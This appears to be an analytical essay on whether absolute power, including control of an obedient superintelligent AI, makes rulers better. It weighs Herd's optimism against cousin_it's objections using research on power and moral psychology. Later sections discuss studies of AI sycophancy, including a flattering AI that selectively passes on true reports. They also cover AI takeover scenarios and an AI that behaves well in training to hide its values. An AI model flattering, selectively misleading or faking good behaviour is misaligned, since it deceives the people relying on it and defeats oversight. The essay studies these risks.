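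In *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (2012), Tost, Gino and Larrick reported four experiments in which people who felt powerful discounted advice from both experts and novices. People who did not feel powerful gave experts more weight than novices. The powerful discounted expert advice partly because they felt they were competing with their advisers. When the researchers encouraged them to feel cooperative, they paid more attention to expertise.

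This result is partly good news for Herd. If rivalry stops powerful people from listening, a ruler without rivals should listen better. But confidence also made powerful people discount advice, and security gives a ruler no reason to become less confident. He may grow more confident as the years pass and nobody proves him wrong.

A ruler can only consider criticism that somebody voices. In *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, the same three researchers found that leaders who felt powerful talked more, which led their teams to communicate less and perform worse. This happened only when the leader held a formal position, because the others then gave way to him. The leaders did not have to threaten or punish anyone. The general's critic might likewise keep quiet just because of the general's rank and how long he has already talked.

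All these studies concern advice about facts or tasks. People may find it even harder to accept advice about whether they are good people. The studies were also too short to show whether a powerful person eventually learns to listen.

### The hubris syndrome

David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who had trained as a doctor, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed in 2009 that holding power for years can cause a personality disorder, especially in leaders who have great success and few constraints. They called it hubris syndrome and listed fourteen symptoms, such as contempt for advice, excessive confidence and a belief that one answers only to God or history. To qualify, a leader had to show at least three, including one of five that Owen and Davidson considered unique to the syndrome. They thought it usually faded after the leader left office.

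If they are right, there is strong reason to doubt that secure power makes people better. An absolutely secure ruler would have long tenure and no constraints, and he would never lose power, which is the cure.

But the evidence is weak. Owen and Davidson worked mainly from biographies and other accounts of American presidents and British prime ministers. They concluded that one president, George W. Bush, and four prime ministers, including Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair, had developed the syndrome. They knew how each career had turned out before they looked for symptoms, and a stubborn leader whose war goes badly looks more hubristic than one whose war goes well. Owen had also been a political opponent of some of the people he diagnosed. Half of the fourteen symptoms are also signs of narcissistic personality disorder, so some of these leaders may have had them before they took office.

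Every leader on their list could also lose an election or the support of colleagues, so these cases can't separate the effects of holding power for a long time from those of fighting to keep it. The advice experiments are better evidence that power makes people overconfident, though they involved much less power.

### Whether good deeds excuse bad ones

Another reason to doubt that people grow better is research on moral licensing, the idea that people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. A ruler who has just built a hospital might feel entitled to flood a valley. If licensing were strong, years of generosity would not improve a person's character, because each good deed would make a bad one easier to justify.

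The best-known early study is by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (2001). Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated one of its experiments with 932 Americans in *Licensing via Credentials*. Their plan was reviewed before they collected any data. Participants first chose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. The strongest applicant was a white woman, a black man or a white man, depending on the group. Most people chose that applicant, and those who picked a woman or a black man had supposedly shown that they were not prejudiced. Participants then read about a job in a setting hostile to women or to black people, and said whether it suited one sex or ethnicity better.

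Licensing predicts that people who have done a good deed will feel freer to prefer a man or a white person. In the story about ethnicity, the earlier choice made almost no difference. In the story about gender, people who had been given the chance to hire a woman later favoured men less. Excluding the few people who preferred a woman, the averages were 0.73 for those given that chance and 1.10 for the others, on a scale where 3 meant the job was much better for men.

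Xiao and colleagues also report that the size of the licensing effect is uncertain across the wider research. Summaries of that research estimate the average effect at 0.18 to 0.32 standard deviations. After corrections for unpublished failures, one method still gave 0.18, but another gave −0.05, which would mean that good deeds very slightly encourage more good deeds.

Choosing the best candidate may not have felt like a good deed, so the experiment does not settle whether licensing exists. But it gives little reason to expect that acting kindly would make a ruler less kind later. Studies in which somebody was watching have also found larger effects, which suggests that people feel licensed partly because they think they have earned a good reputation. A ruler who did not care about his reputation would have less reason to feel licensed. But removing this objection helps Herd only a little,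 because even if licensing does not exist, practising kindness may not make people kinder.

### Whether thinking about ethics improves conduct

If long reflection makes people better, professors of ethics should behave better than their colleagues. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other fields at American universities. They asked about voting, giving to charity, donating blood and organs, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother, among other things. They checked some of the answers against voting records and sent the professors emails that appeared to come from students.

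The ethicists had stricter opinions on some subjects. About 60% of them said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, which was not clearly different from the share in the other two groups. The ethicists did not behave unequivocally better than both other groups on any subject.

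These professors had secure jobs, plenty of time to think, and colleagues whose work was to find flaws in their arguments. Herd expects people to improve under fairly similar conditions. The professors' reflection seems to have changed their beliefs more than their behavior.

A single class had a larger effect on students. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) randomly assigned 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Among students who had discussed meat, the share of campus dining card purchases that contained it fell from 52% to 45%, while it stayed at 52% among the others. This is direct evidence that an argument can change conduct, even when nobody is checking what each student eats.

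However, the students had not chosen their topic. Their teachers gave them an uncomfortable argument and had them discuss it with others, whereas a ruler would have to seek out arguments that might require him to give something up. The students also gave up little, because vegetarian lunches were sold at the same counter. This fits Herd's point that people act well more readily when it takes little sacrifice, but it also means the class may have changed the students' beliefs about animals without making them more caring in general.

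Schwitzgebel has suggested that most people aim to be about as good as the people around them, not good by any absolute standard. An ethicist who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong therefore still eats it if her colleagues do. Someone with absolute power has no peers to compare himself with. He might compare himself with saints, but he could also choose Stalin and feel that he had already done enough.

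### Why coherence is not enough

Herd uses "purify" to mean that secure reflection will make a person's beliefs and values more consistent with one another. He concedes that this is very good if those beliefs and values are good on balance, and very bad if together they make the person want outcomes that other people would hate.

Suppose the general believes that nobody should suffer needlessly, and also that the people of one province deserve to suffer because they once supported his enemies. If he notices the conflict, he can resolve it by forgiving the province or by deciding that suffering which punishes disloyalty is never needless. Logic alone doesn't determine which he should choose. He will probably keep the belief he feels more strongly about, or the one that supports more of his other beliefs.

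People will therefore tend to lose attitudes that don't fit with the rest of their outlook, whether these are stray prejudices in someone who mostly wishes others well or moments of pity in someone who mostly wants revenge. A cruel man's inconsistency can protect people, as when he spares a prisoner because she reminds him of his sister. He will make fewer such exceptions the more thoroughly he thinks through his principles, and the fanatics whom Althaus fears have very orderly beliefs.

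Consistency may not remove every hatred, even in someone whose goodwill outweighs his ill will. The ruler who cared slightly about 99 subjects and hated the hundredth had no contradiction to resolve, since a person can consistently love his friends and hate his enemy. Herd finds it unlikely that people could hold grudges for centuries. This is untested because no one has lived that long, although families and nations have kept some grudges going for centuries by teaching them to their children.

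Herd predicts that most people who reflected for long enough would reach roughly the same view, which he calls libertarian utilitarianism. They would want other people to be free and happy while keeping a large share of resources for their own projects. Philosophers spend their careers making their moral views consistent, and they have not converged on this view. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed nearly 1,800 of them in 2020, about 37% favoured virtue ethics, 32% deontology (the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do) and 31% consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. Herd could reply that a thirty-year career is a short time to think about ethics, and that philosophers gain attention by disagreeing.

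### The objection from comfort

A commenter on the 2026 debate argued that comfort breeds complacency. In the commenter's view, people usually make moral and intellectual progress through hard work and unpleasant feelings, which they face more often through necessity or accident than because they decided to improve. The commenter thought discontented people try entertainment and shopping first, and turn to the hard work of changing themselves only when they run out of distractions, which an absolute ruler would never do.

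The commenter imagines a ruler who is three years old and gets whatever he asks for. He faces difficulties only if he asks for them, and his mind matures only if he asks for that too. The commenter thinks he would be very unlikely to grow into the best version of himself, and that how he turned out would depend on his whims. The commenter doubts that an adult with unlimited power would do reliably better.

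Unlike the child in the thought experiment, an adult has already had decades of sharing, losing and apologising, and may understand what he would miss if he stopped learning. But people do owe much of their character to things they would never have asked for, as the thought experiment suggests, such as being told at age three that it is somebody else's turn. The casino payments in North Carolina made children more considerate, but those children still had parents and teachers who could say no to them.

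Hardship improves people less reliably than the objection implies. People exposed to war often became more cooperative. Many people also say that a terrible experience made them better, but Patricia Frazier and colleagues (2009) followed 122 students who went through a traumatic event between two surveys, and found that the growth the students reported was largely unrelated to how much they had actually changed. Being criticized, given responsibility and told no may improve character more than suffering does, and a society can provide all three without making anyone miserable.

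Herd's longer post relies on how much time the ruler would have. He finds it hard to believe that someone would choose an unimaginative future and never change his mind. The commenter says this assumes the ruler has a small, constant chance each day of making the wish that leads to a good future. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, he has about a 97% chance of making the wish within a hundred years.

But he might make a different wish first. He could ask to feel perfectly content with himself, or to stop hearing about his subjects, and never think about the question again. If on any given day he is three times as likely to make such a wish as the good one, his chance of making the good one first is 1 in 4, however long he lives. Extra time helps only if his mistakes remain reversible and he keeps some desire to reconsider them.

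### Herd's reply gives up the claim of growth

Herd told the commenter that he does not expect anyone to change their values. He argued that the ruler need not care about correctness or coherence, because most people already feel more goodwill than ill will. In his view, a ruler with that balance of feeling only has to ask for people's lives to be made better. He added that he had never said a good outcome was guaranteed.

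This reply answers the objection about complacency. A lazy ruler can give orders as well as an ambitious one, and if he already wants his subjects to be happy, it doesn't matter whether he ever improves himself.

But it abandons the claim that secure power makes people better. In his longer post, Herd said his central point was that a ruler's starting values probably would not determine the long-term outcome, but if values do not change, the starting values determine a great deal.

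The two statements can be partly reconciled if Herd means that a ruler's deepest concerns stay the same while he learns how to act on them. A king who always cared a little about his servants might discover that they sleep in a freezing attic, and have it heated. His conduct improves because he knows more, though he cares about their comfort no more than before. This kind of improvement is believable, and criticism or good information could bring it about.

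It would not help a servant whom the king wanted to be cold. It would also do little to help anyone whose interests clashed with something the king wanted much more than their welfare, since learning about their loss would not make him care about it more.

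## The case of one person commanding a superintelligent AI

Herd thinks it fairly likely that the first superintelligent AI will follow instructions instead of acting on good values of its own, and that one person or a few people will control it. He combines his two claims about character to work out how such a person would treat everyone else.

### Herd's argument

Herd's case for optimism runs roughly as follows.

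1. An obedient superintelligence would remove danger, scarcity and ignorance from its controller's life. Nobody could overthrow him, he could have anything made for him, and he could get a true answer to almost any question.
2. In such good circumstances, most people have more goodwill than ill will towards others.
3. So do most powerful people, although they are somewhat worse than average.
4. Even very weak goodwill would be enough, because the controller would give up almost nothing by making everyone rich.
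5. Years of safety and honest advice would correct many of his mistakes and probably improve his character.
6. One secure controller would therefore probably bring about a good future.

Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99% if one person gains control and keeps it for as long as they want. He puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 1% to 10%, mainly because the controller might be a truly cruel person whom no amount of safety would improve. Herd calls these guesses unreliable and says he has found almost no other close analysis of the question.

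These ranges cover every possibility, which leaves no room for futures that are merely poor. Herd thinks that dull or mediocre futures are unlikely to last. He jokes that people might have to celebrate a weekly holiday in the ruler's honour for a thousand years, but expects the games and food to be good. But he also lists rulers who are not cruel but want something strange, or who make a serious moral mistake and never correct it. If there is a 5% chance that the ruler is cruel, and a 10% chance that a ruler who is not cruel makes such a mistake, the chance of a bad outcome is 14.5%, which is outside Herd's range.

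Herd argues only that one person controlling a superintelligent AI would be less dangerous than many people who each had an AI capable of taking over the world. He does not recommend putting one person in charge if there is any better choice. He would rather people slowed down or did not build such an AI until they understood it better.

He also thinks a small, cooperative group would be safer than one person. If each of three people had a 5% chance of being dangerous, independently of the others, the chance that at least two were dangerous would be 0.7%. But people who seize power together usually choose one another, so their characters may be alike. The members would also need some assurance that none of them could use the AI against the rest.

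### What cousin_it expects instead

cousin_it expects a terrible outcome. He argues that rulers have usually treated people worse when they had more power over them and less need to answer for it. Leopold II is his main example, but he also imagines a head of department who bullies a junior clerk more than a senior one. The head's own job is equally safe in both cases, so insecurity cannot explain the difference.

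Herd could accept this as a description of the past and still expect the pattern to reverse, because a department head needs work from his clerks and has superiors to please. cousin_it therefore adds reasons to fear a ruler who wants nothing from his subjects. Such a ruler might get rid of them or, even if he wished them well, force his religion or ideology on them. He would probably also want an AI that agreed with him, and might come to think of other people as less important or less real.

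cousin_it's last worry is that several rulers might compete, and that those who cared least about ordinary people would win. Herd agrees that rivals with powerful AIs would be dangerous, which is one of his reasons for preferring a single ruler. He expects whoever is ahead to sabotage the others, so that the contest would soon end. But the single ruler would then be the person who won it, and contests of this kind tend to favour the ruthless.

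### A ruler who needs nobody

Rulers have always needed people to farm, fight and collect taxes. Leopold's agents took hostages because he wanted rubber, and Olson's bandit left his subjects their property because he wanted to tax it. A ruler whose AI ran the farms, factories and armies would lose both the reason to exploit people and the selfish reason to keep them alive and well.

Herd and cousin_it both cite the fate of Native Americans. cousin_it sees them as people whose labour the early United States did not need. Herd says Americans wiped them out to take their land, and that a ruler with superhuman technology would not have to take anything from anyone. Both descriptions largely fit, so the question is whether people would still occupy something the ruler wants. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a ruler who could collect sunlight in space could leave the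 whole planet to its inhabitants and lose almost none of the energy available to him. This favours Herd, unless the ruler wants Earth itself, as he might, because he grew up there and nearly everything he is attached to is there.

cousin_it also worries about what the ruler would do with the resources he spared. He might keep only some people, or have the AI design new creatures that he liked better. Commenters debated a similar possibility under the online copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, an essay by Tom Davidson. One argued that Hitler protected his inner circle because he needed it, and that if he could easily have replaced people with AIs, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. Another replied that once people have met their physical needs, most of what they want is for other people to feel or behave in certain ways towards them, and that imitations would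 not satisfy them. The commenter who had raised Hitler answered that AIs could be funnier, braver and more attractive than people, so a dictator might prefer their company.

Nobody knows whether AI companions would satisfy a ruler for centuries. But even if he needs human company, that need would do more to prevent extinction than to prevent mistreatment. A ruler who wants love may need only a few thousand people, and one who enjoys being feared needs people to fear him.

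Past rulers also depended on soldiers who could refuse to obey. In December 1989, the Romanian army fired on protesters and then joined them, and Nicolae Ceaușescu's dictatorship collapsed. With an army of obedient machines, Ceaușescu would not have had to fear a mutiny, and on Herd's account he might have been a milder ruler. But if he had still ordered the machines to shoot protesters, they would have kept shooting.

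### A ruler who does not die

Someone whose AI could stop him from ageing would have centuries to change his mind, and would not have to worry about ambitious heirs.

His subjects, however, could no longer hope to outlive him. Within a month of Stalin's death in March 1953, his successors ordered the release of about 1.2 million prisoners. China began to abandon Mao's economic policies about two years after he died in 1976. In both countries, the men who made these changes had served the old ruler and had been unable or afraid to make them while he lived.

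Small risks also add up over a very long reign. If a ruler has a 0.1% chance each year of doing something terrible and irreversible, the chance that he has done it is about 3% after thirty years and 63% after a thousand. Growing wiser would keep the total risk low only if it lowered the yearly risk quickly enough.

### What accurate advice could prevent

Herd thinks that bad information may have caused most of the deaths under dictatorships. In one of his examples, the party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan promised Nikita Khrushchev in 1959 that he would triple meat production. Officials slaughtered so many animals to meet the target that they crippled production for years, and the party chief killed himself.

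An AI could have counted the cows. It would have no career to protect, and it need not go quiet when a powerful leader talks, as people did in the research by Tost and colleagues. For a ruler who wants his people to eat, it would be much better than frightened officials. It would help less in cases like the later stages of Mao's famine, when the ruler had already been told that people were starving. Good information would also help a cruel ruler, who could use an AI capable of finding every hungry village to find all his critics.

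### Whether the ruler would hear the truth

cousin_it doubts that a ruler would accept an honest AI, because rulers have always wanted yes-men. He cites the US government's demand that the AI company Anthropic not let its AI restrict what the government did. That example concerns obedience, which is different from flattery. An officer can carry out every order and still report that the battle is lost.

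Herd admits that today's AI systems are highly sycophantic, meaning that they flatter users and agree with them too much. Companies train them partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly, and people often give high ratings to answers that agree with them. But he expects sycophancy to stop being a large problem before AI can take over the world, because an AI that could not tell truth from flattery would be bad at strategy and invention. He thinks a ruler who wanted flattery would then have to ask for it, and would remember having asked.

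Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how much 11 AI models flattered people who asked for advice. On average, the models approved of what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than human advisers. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

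In one of three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical AI. Those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again.

These people had not asked for flattery, and many seem not to have noticed it. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants described the flattering AI in words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. An AI could likewise flatter a ruler who had not asked for flattery, and he could believe it was honest.

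The experiment may exaggerate the harm of flattery, because the researchers instructed the critical AI to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified. Some of the difference may therefore have come from people softening when the AI criticised them. That would be encouraging for Herd, whose argument depends on the ruler listening when his AI tells him he is wrong. Cheng and colleagues also recorded only what participants said they were willing to do, and did not check whether anyone apologised.

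Flattery could also change how a ruler sees himself. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who had talked to an agreeable AI became more extreme and certain in their opinions. They also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. A ruler who is sure of his empathy may see little need to ask his subjects how they feel.

People may also dislike an AI that puts accuracy first. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed subjects such as the four-day working week with one of four versions of the same AI model. One of these, the accurate version, had instructions to judge claims on their merits and disagree respectfully when appropriate. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept wrong answers. The accurate version finished with the right answer 82%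 of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most flattering version 9%. But people rated the accurate version 3.66 out of 5 for respectfulness and the most flattering one 4.47, and they trusted the accurate version less than the ordinary one.

Naveed and Fain do not claim that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. The versions differed in warmth as well as agreement, so people may have objected to the accurate version's manner. A superintelligence could probably be both honest and charming. Flattery also did not affect how often people changed their opinions in these conversations.

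Unlike the participants in these studies, a ruler could alter his AI. He might complain that it was rude one day and gloomy the next, and have it adjusted each time. After enough adjustments, it might flatter him constantly, even though he would not remember ever asking it to lie.

Even an AI that never lies could mislead him. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated conversations between a flattering chatbot and a user who reasons perfectly from what the chatbot says. The paper's figures can describe a ruler who wonders whether a province is plotting against him. The province is loyal, and each report from it has a 60% chance of looking reassuring and a 40% chance of looking suspicious. Every day the AI sees two reports and passes on one.

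An honest AI picks one of the day's two reports at random, so 60% of what the ruler hears is reassuring, and he gradually learns the truth. A flattering AI picks whichever report best fits what he has just said. If he says he suspects a plot, the AI gives him a suspicious report unless both reports are reassuring. Both are reassuring 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so he hears something suspicious 64% of the time.

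If he believes the AI is choosing reports at random, each suspicious report multiplies the odds he gives to a plot by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), and each reassuring report divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, he will be more than 99% certain of a plot once he has heard twelve more suspicious reports than reassuring ones, even though all the reports are true.

In the simulations, this false certainty was less common when the chatbot could state only truths or when the user knew that it might flatter, but neither precaution eliminated it. Chandra and colleagues did not study real people. A ruler could also protect himself by asking to see both reports, but nobody can read every report about billions of subjects, so he would have to let his AI choose what to show him.

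Herd's point about competence does not remove this danger. A superintelligence would know the province was loyal, but whether it told the ruler would depend on what its makers had trained it to do and what he had rewarded since.

A commenter on the 2026 debate raised a similar problem about values. The AI could truthfully tell the ruler that he would be happier if he studied Confucianism, or Christianity, or Scientology. Its suggestion might shape the person he became, so the people who trained the AI could greatly influence his moral development.

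### Harm without ill will

A ruler with real goodwill can still be wrong about what is good for others. In the simple rule, he has to rely on his own estimate of *b*, the other person's gain. One of cousin_it's examples is a ruler who forces gay people into conversion therapy. Suppose the ruler thinks the therapy will benefit a man by 10, but it will harm him by 10. The more the ruler cares about the man, the more he will give up to impose the therapy.

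Herd's risks include lasting moral mistakes, such as failing to recognise that AIs with feelings deserve moral concern. He takes some comfort in thinking that the ruler would gain nothing from such mistakes, whereas slavery and factory farming have profited the people who defended them.

That is a reasonable hope for farm animals. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, but few who eat them wish them harm. If an AI could make identical meat without animals, most people would have little reason to keep the farms. But a ruler who loved nature might fill other planets with wildlife without ever considering how many of the animals would starve or be eaten alive.

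His own AIs are a harder case. Nobody knows whether AI systems can suffer. His wealth and safety would depend on their work, so if they could suffer, he would have as strong a motive as the Russian nobles had to believe the arrangement was fair. He could ask the AIs whether they minded, but if their makers had trained them to serve cheerfully, their answer would be poor evidence.

An absolute ruler can at least correct a mistake quickly once he sees it. Tsar Alexander II freed Russia's serfs by decree in 1861, although many nobles objected, while the United States ended slavery only through a civil war. But Alexander acted partly out of fear of revolt. In 1856 he told the nobles of Moscow that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait until it began to abolish itself from below. A perfectly secure ruler would not have that reason to act.

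### Whether a human ruler would be worse than an AI

An AI that does not reliably obey anyone might take over the world for itself. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) asks whether that would be worse than a person using AI to take over. He leans towards thinking the AI's takeover would be less bad, though he calls his essay a rough research note.

Davidson thinks that today's AI systems are kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. Companies reward AI systems for this in training, whereas evolution and ordinary life have often rewarded people for being selfish. He also thinks an AI is less likely than a person to be sadistic or vengeful. He adds that an AI able to seize the world would have to be very intelligent, and so would avoid some disastrous blunders that a person might make.

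He recognises that an AI that seizes power would not be typical, and nor would a person who does so. This could reverse his comparison, because AIs could be better than people on average while the ones that seize power are worse than the people who do. Suppose that people's values average 0 on some scale of goodness, with a standard deviation of 1. AI systems average 1, but nobody is sure what they will be like, so their standard deviation is 3. If values follow a bell curve and only those below −1 seize power, the people who do so will average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.8.

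Davidson doubts that seizing power depends so directly on having bad values. An AI whose makers succeeded in making it kind might still take over because they failed to make it obedient. But a person who took over would probably have a worse character than most. Still, he grants that people often behave badly because they gain something by it, and he agrees with Herd that a ruler who already had security and abundance might behave better.

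Some commenters on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thought its conclusion depended on how hard it is to give an AI good values. If this is easy, an AI that took over might well be kind, but if it is hard, the AI's values could be almost anything. Good behaviour in training would then be weak evidence of good values, since a clever AI would behave well there whatever its values. Another commenter argued that an AI would be more likely than a human dictator to cause human extinction, because its goals might leave no place for people, while hardly any competent person wants everyone dead. As long as some people survive under a dictator, their situation might one day improve.

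Davidson and his critics are comparing two disasters. Even if the critics are right, a human ruler could be much better than a hostile AI and still treat people terribly. If Davidson is right, developers should worry less about an AI with its own values and more about one that obeys whoever controls it.

### Whether spreading the AI would be more dangerous

Herd and cousin_it agree that it would be better not to build superintelligent AI, or to build one that acted on good values instead of obeying particular people. They disagree about which arrangement would be worse if people did build an obedient one. Herd's preference for a single ruler depends on his answer to that question as well as on his claims about human character.

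Herd argues that powerful AI differs from earlier weapons because its owner could use it to invent new weapons and build still more powerful AI. He compares it to a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb. If many people had such an AI, the world would need a defence against every weapon they might invent. He thinks that preventing disaster would require watching everyone, and that whoever did the watching would hold the concentrated power that giving AI to many people was supposed to avoid.

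cousin_it replies that defences improve too. Other people's AIs could find a cure for a virus that someone had made in a basement, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. He admits that someone might invent a weapon that nobody could stop, but thinks the danger from absolute rulers is much more certain. He also argues that spreading power has usually helped the people it affects, as when India's recurring great famines stopped after independence.

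The risk of catastrophe depends heavily on how well defences work, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose ten million people each have a superintelligent AI, and one in a million of them tries to cause a catastrophe each year, which makes ten attempts a year. If defences stop 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds within ten years is about 63%. If they stop 99.99%, it is about 1%. Nobody yet knows what share of attempts defences would stop, and it may differ between viruses, drones and weapons not yet invented.

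There may be options besides one ruler and unrestricted AI for everyone. A commenter on the debate suggested giving most people access to powerful AI that would refuse to help with weapons, under restrictions the public chose democratically. Herd would ask who could enforce the restrictions, since an AI strong enough to stop everyone else could also help its controller attack them. He is less opposed to sharing weaker systems, and thinks wide access to today's AI probably makes the world safer. He says he would be undecided between the two dangers if he did not worry about AIs disobeying their owners, a risk he expects to grow as more people build them.

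Herd's belief that most people have some goodwill gives little reassurance about giving the AI to many people, because the few without goodwill would have it too. Ten million owners would almost certainly include thousands of dangerous people, though each would face opposition from everyone else's AI. There is a good chance that a single ruler would not be dangerous, but if he were, nobody could oppose him.
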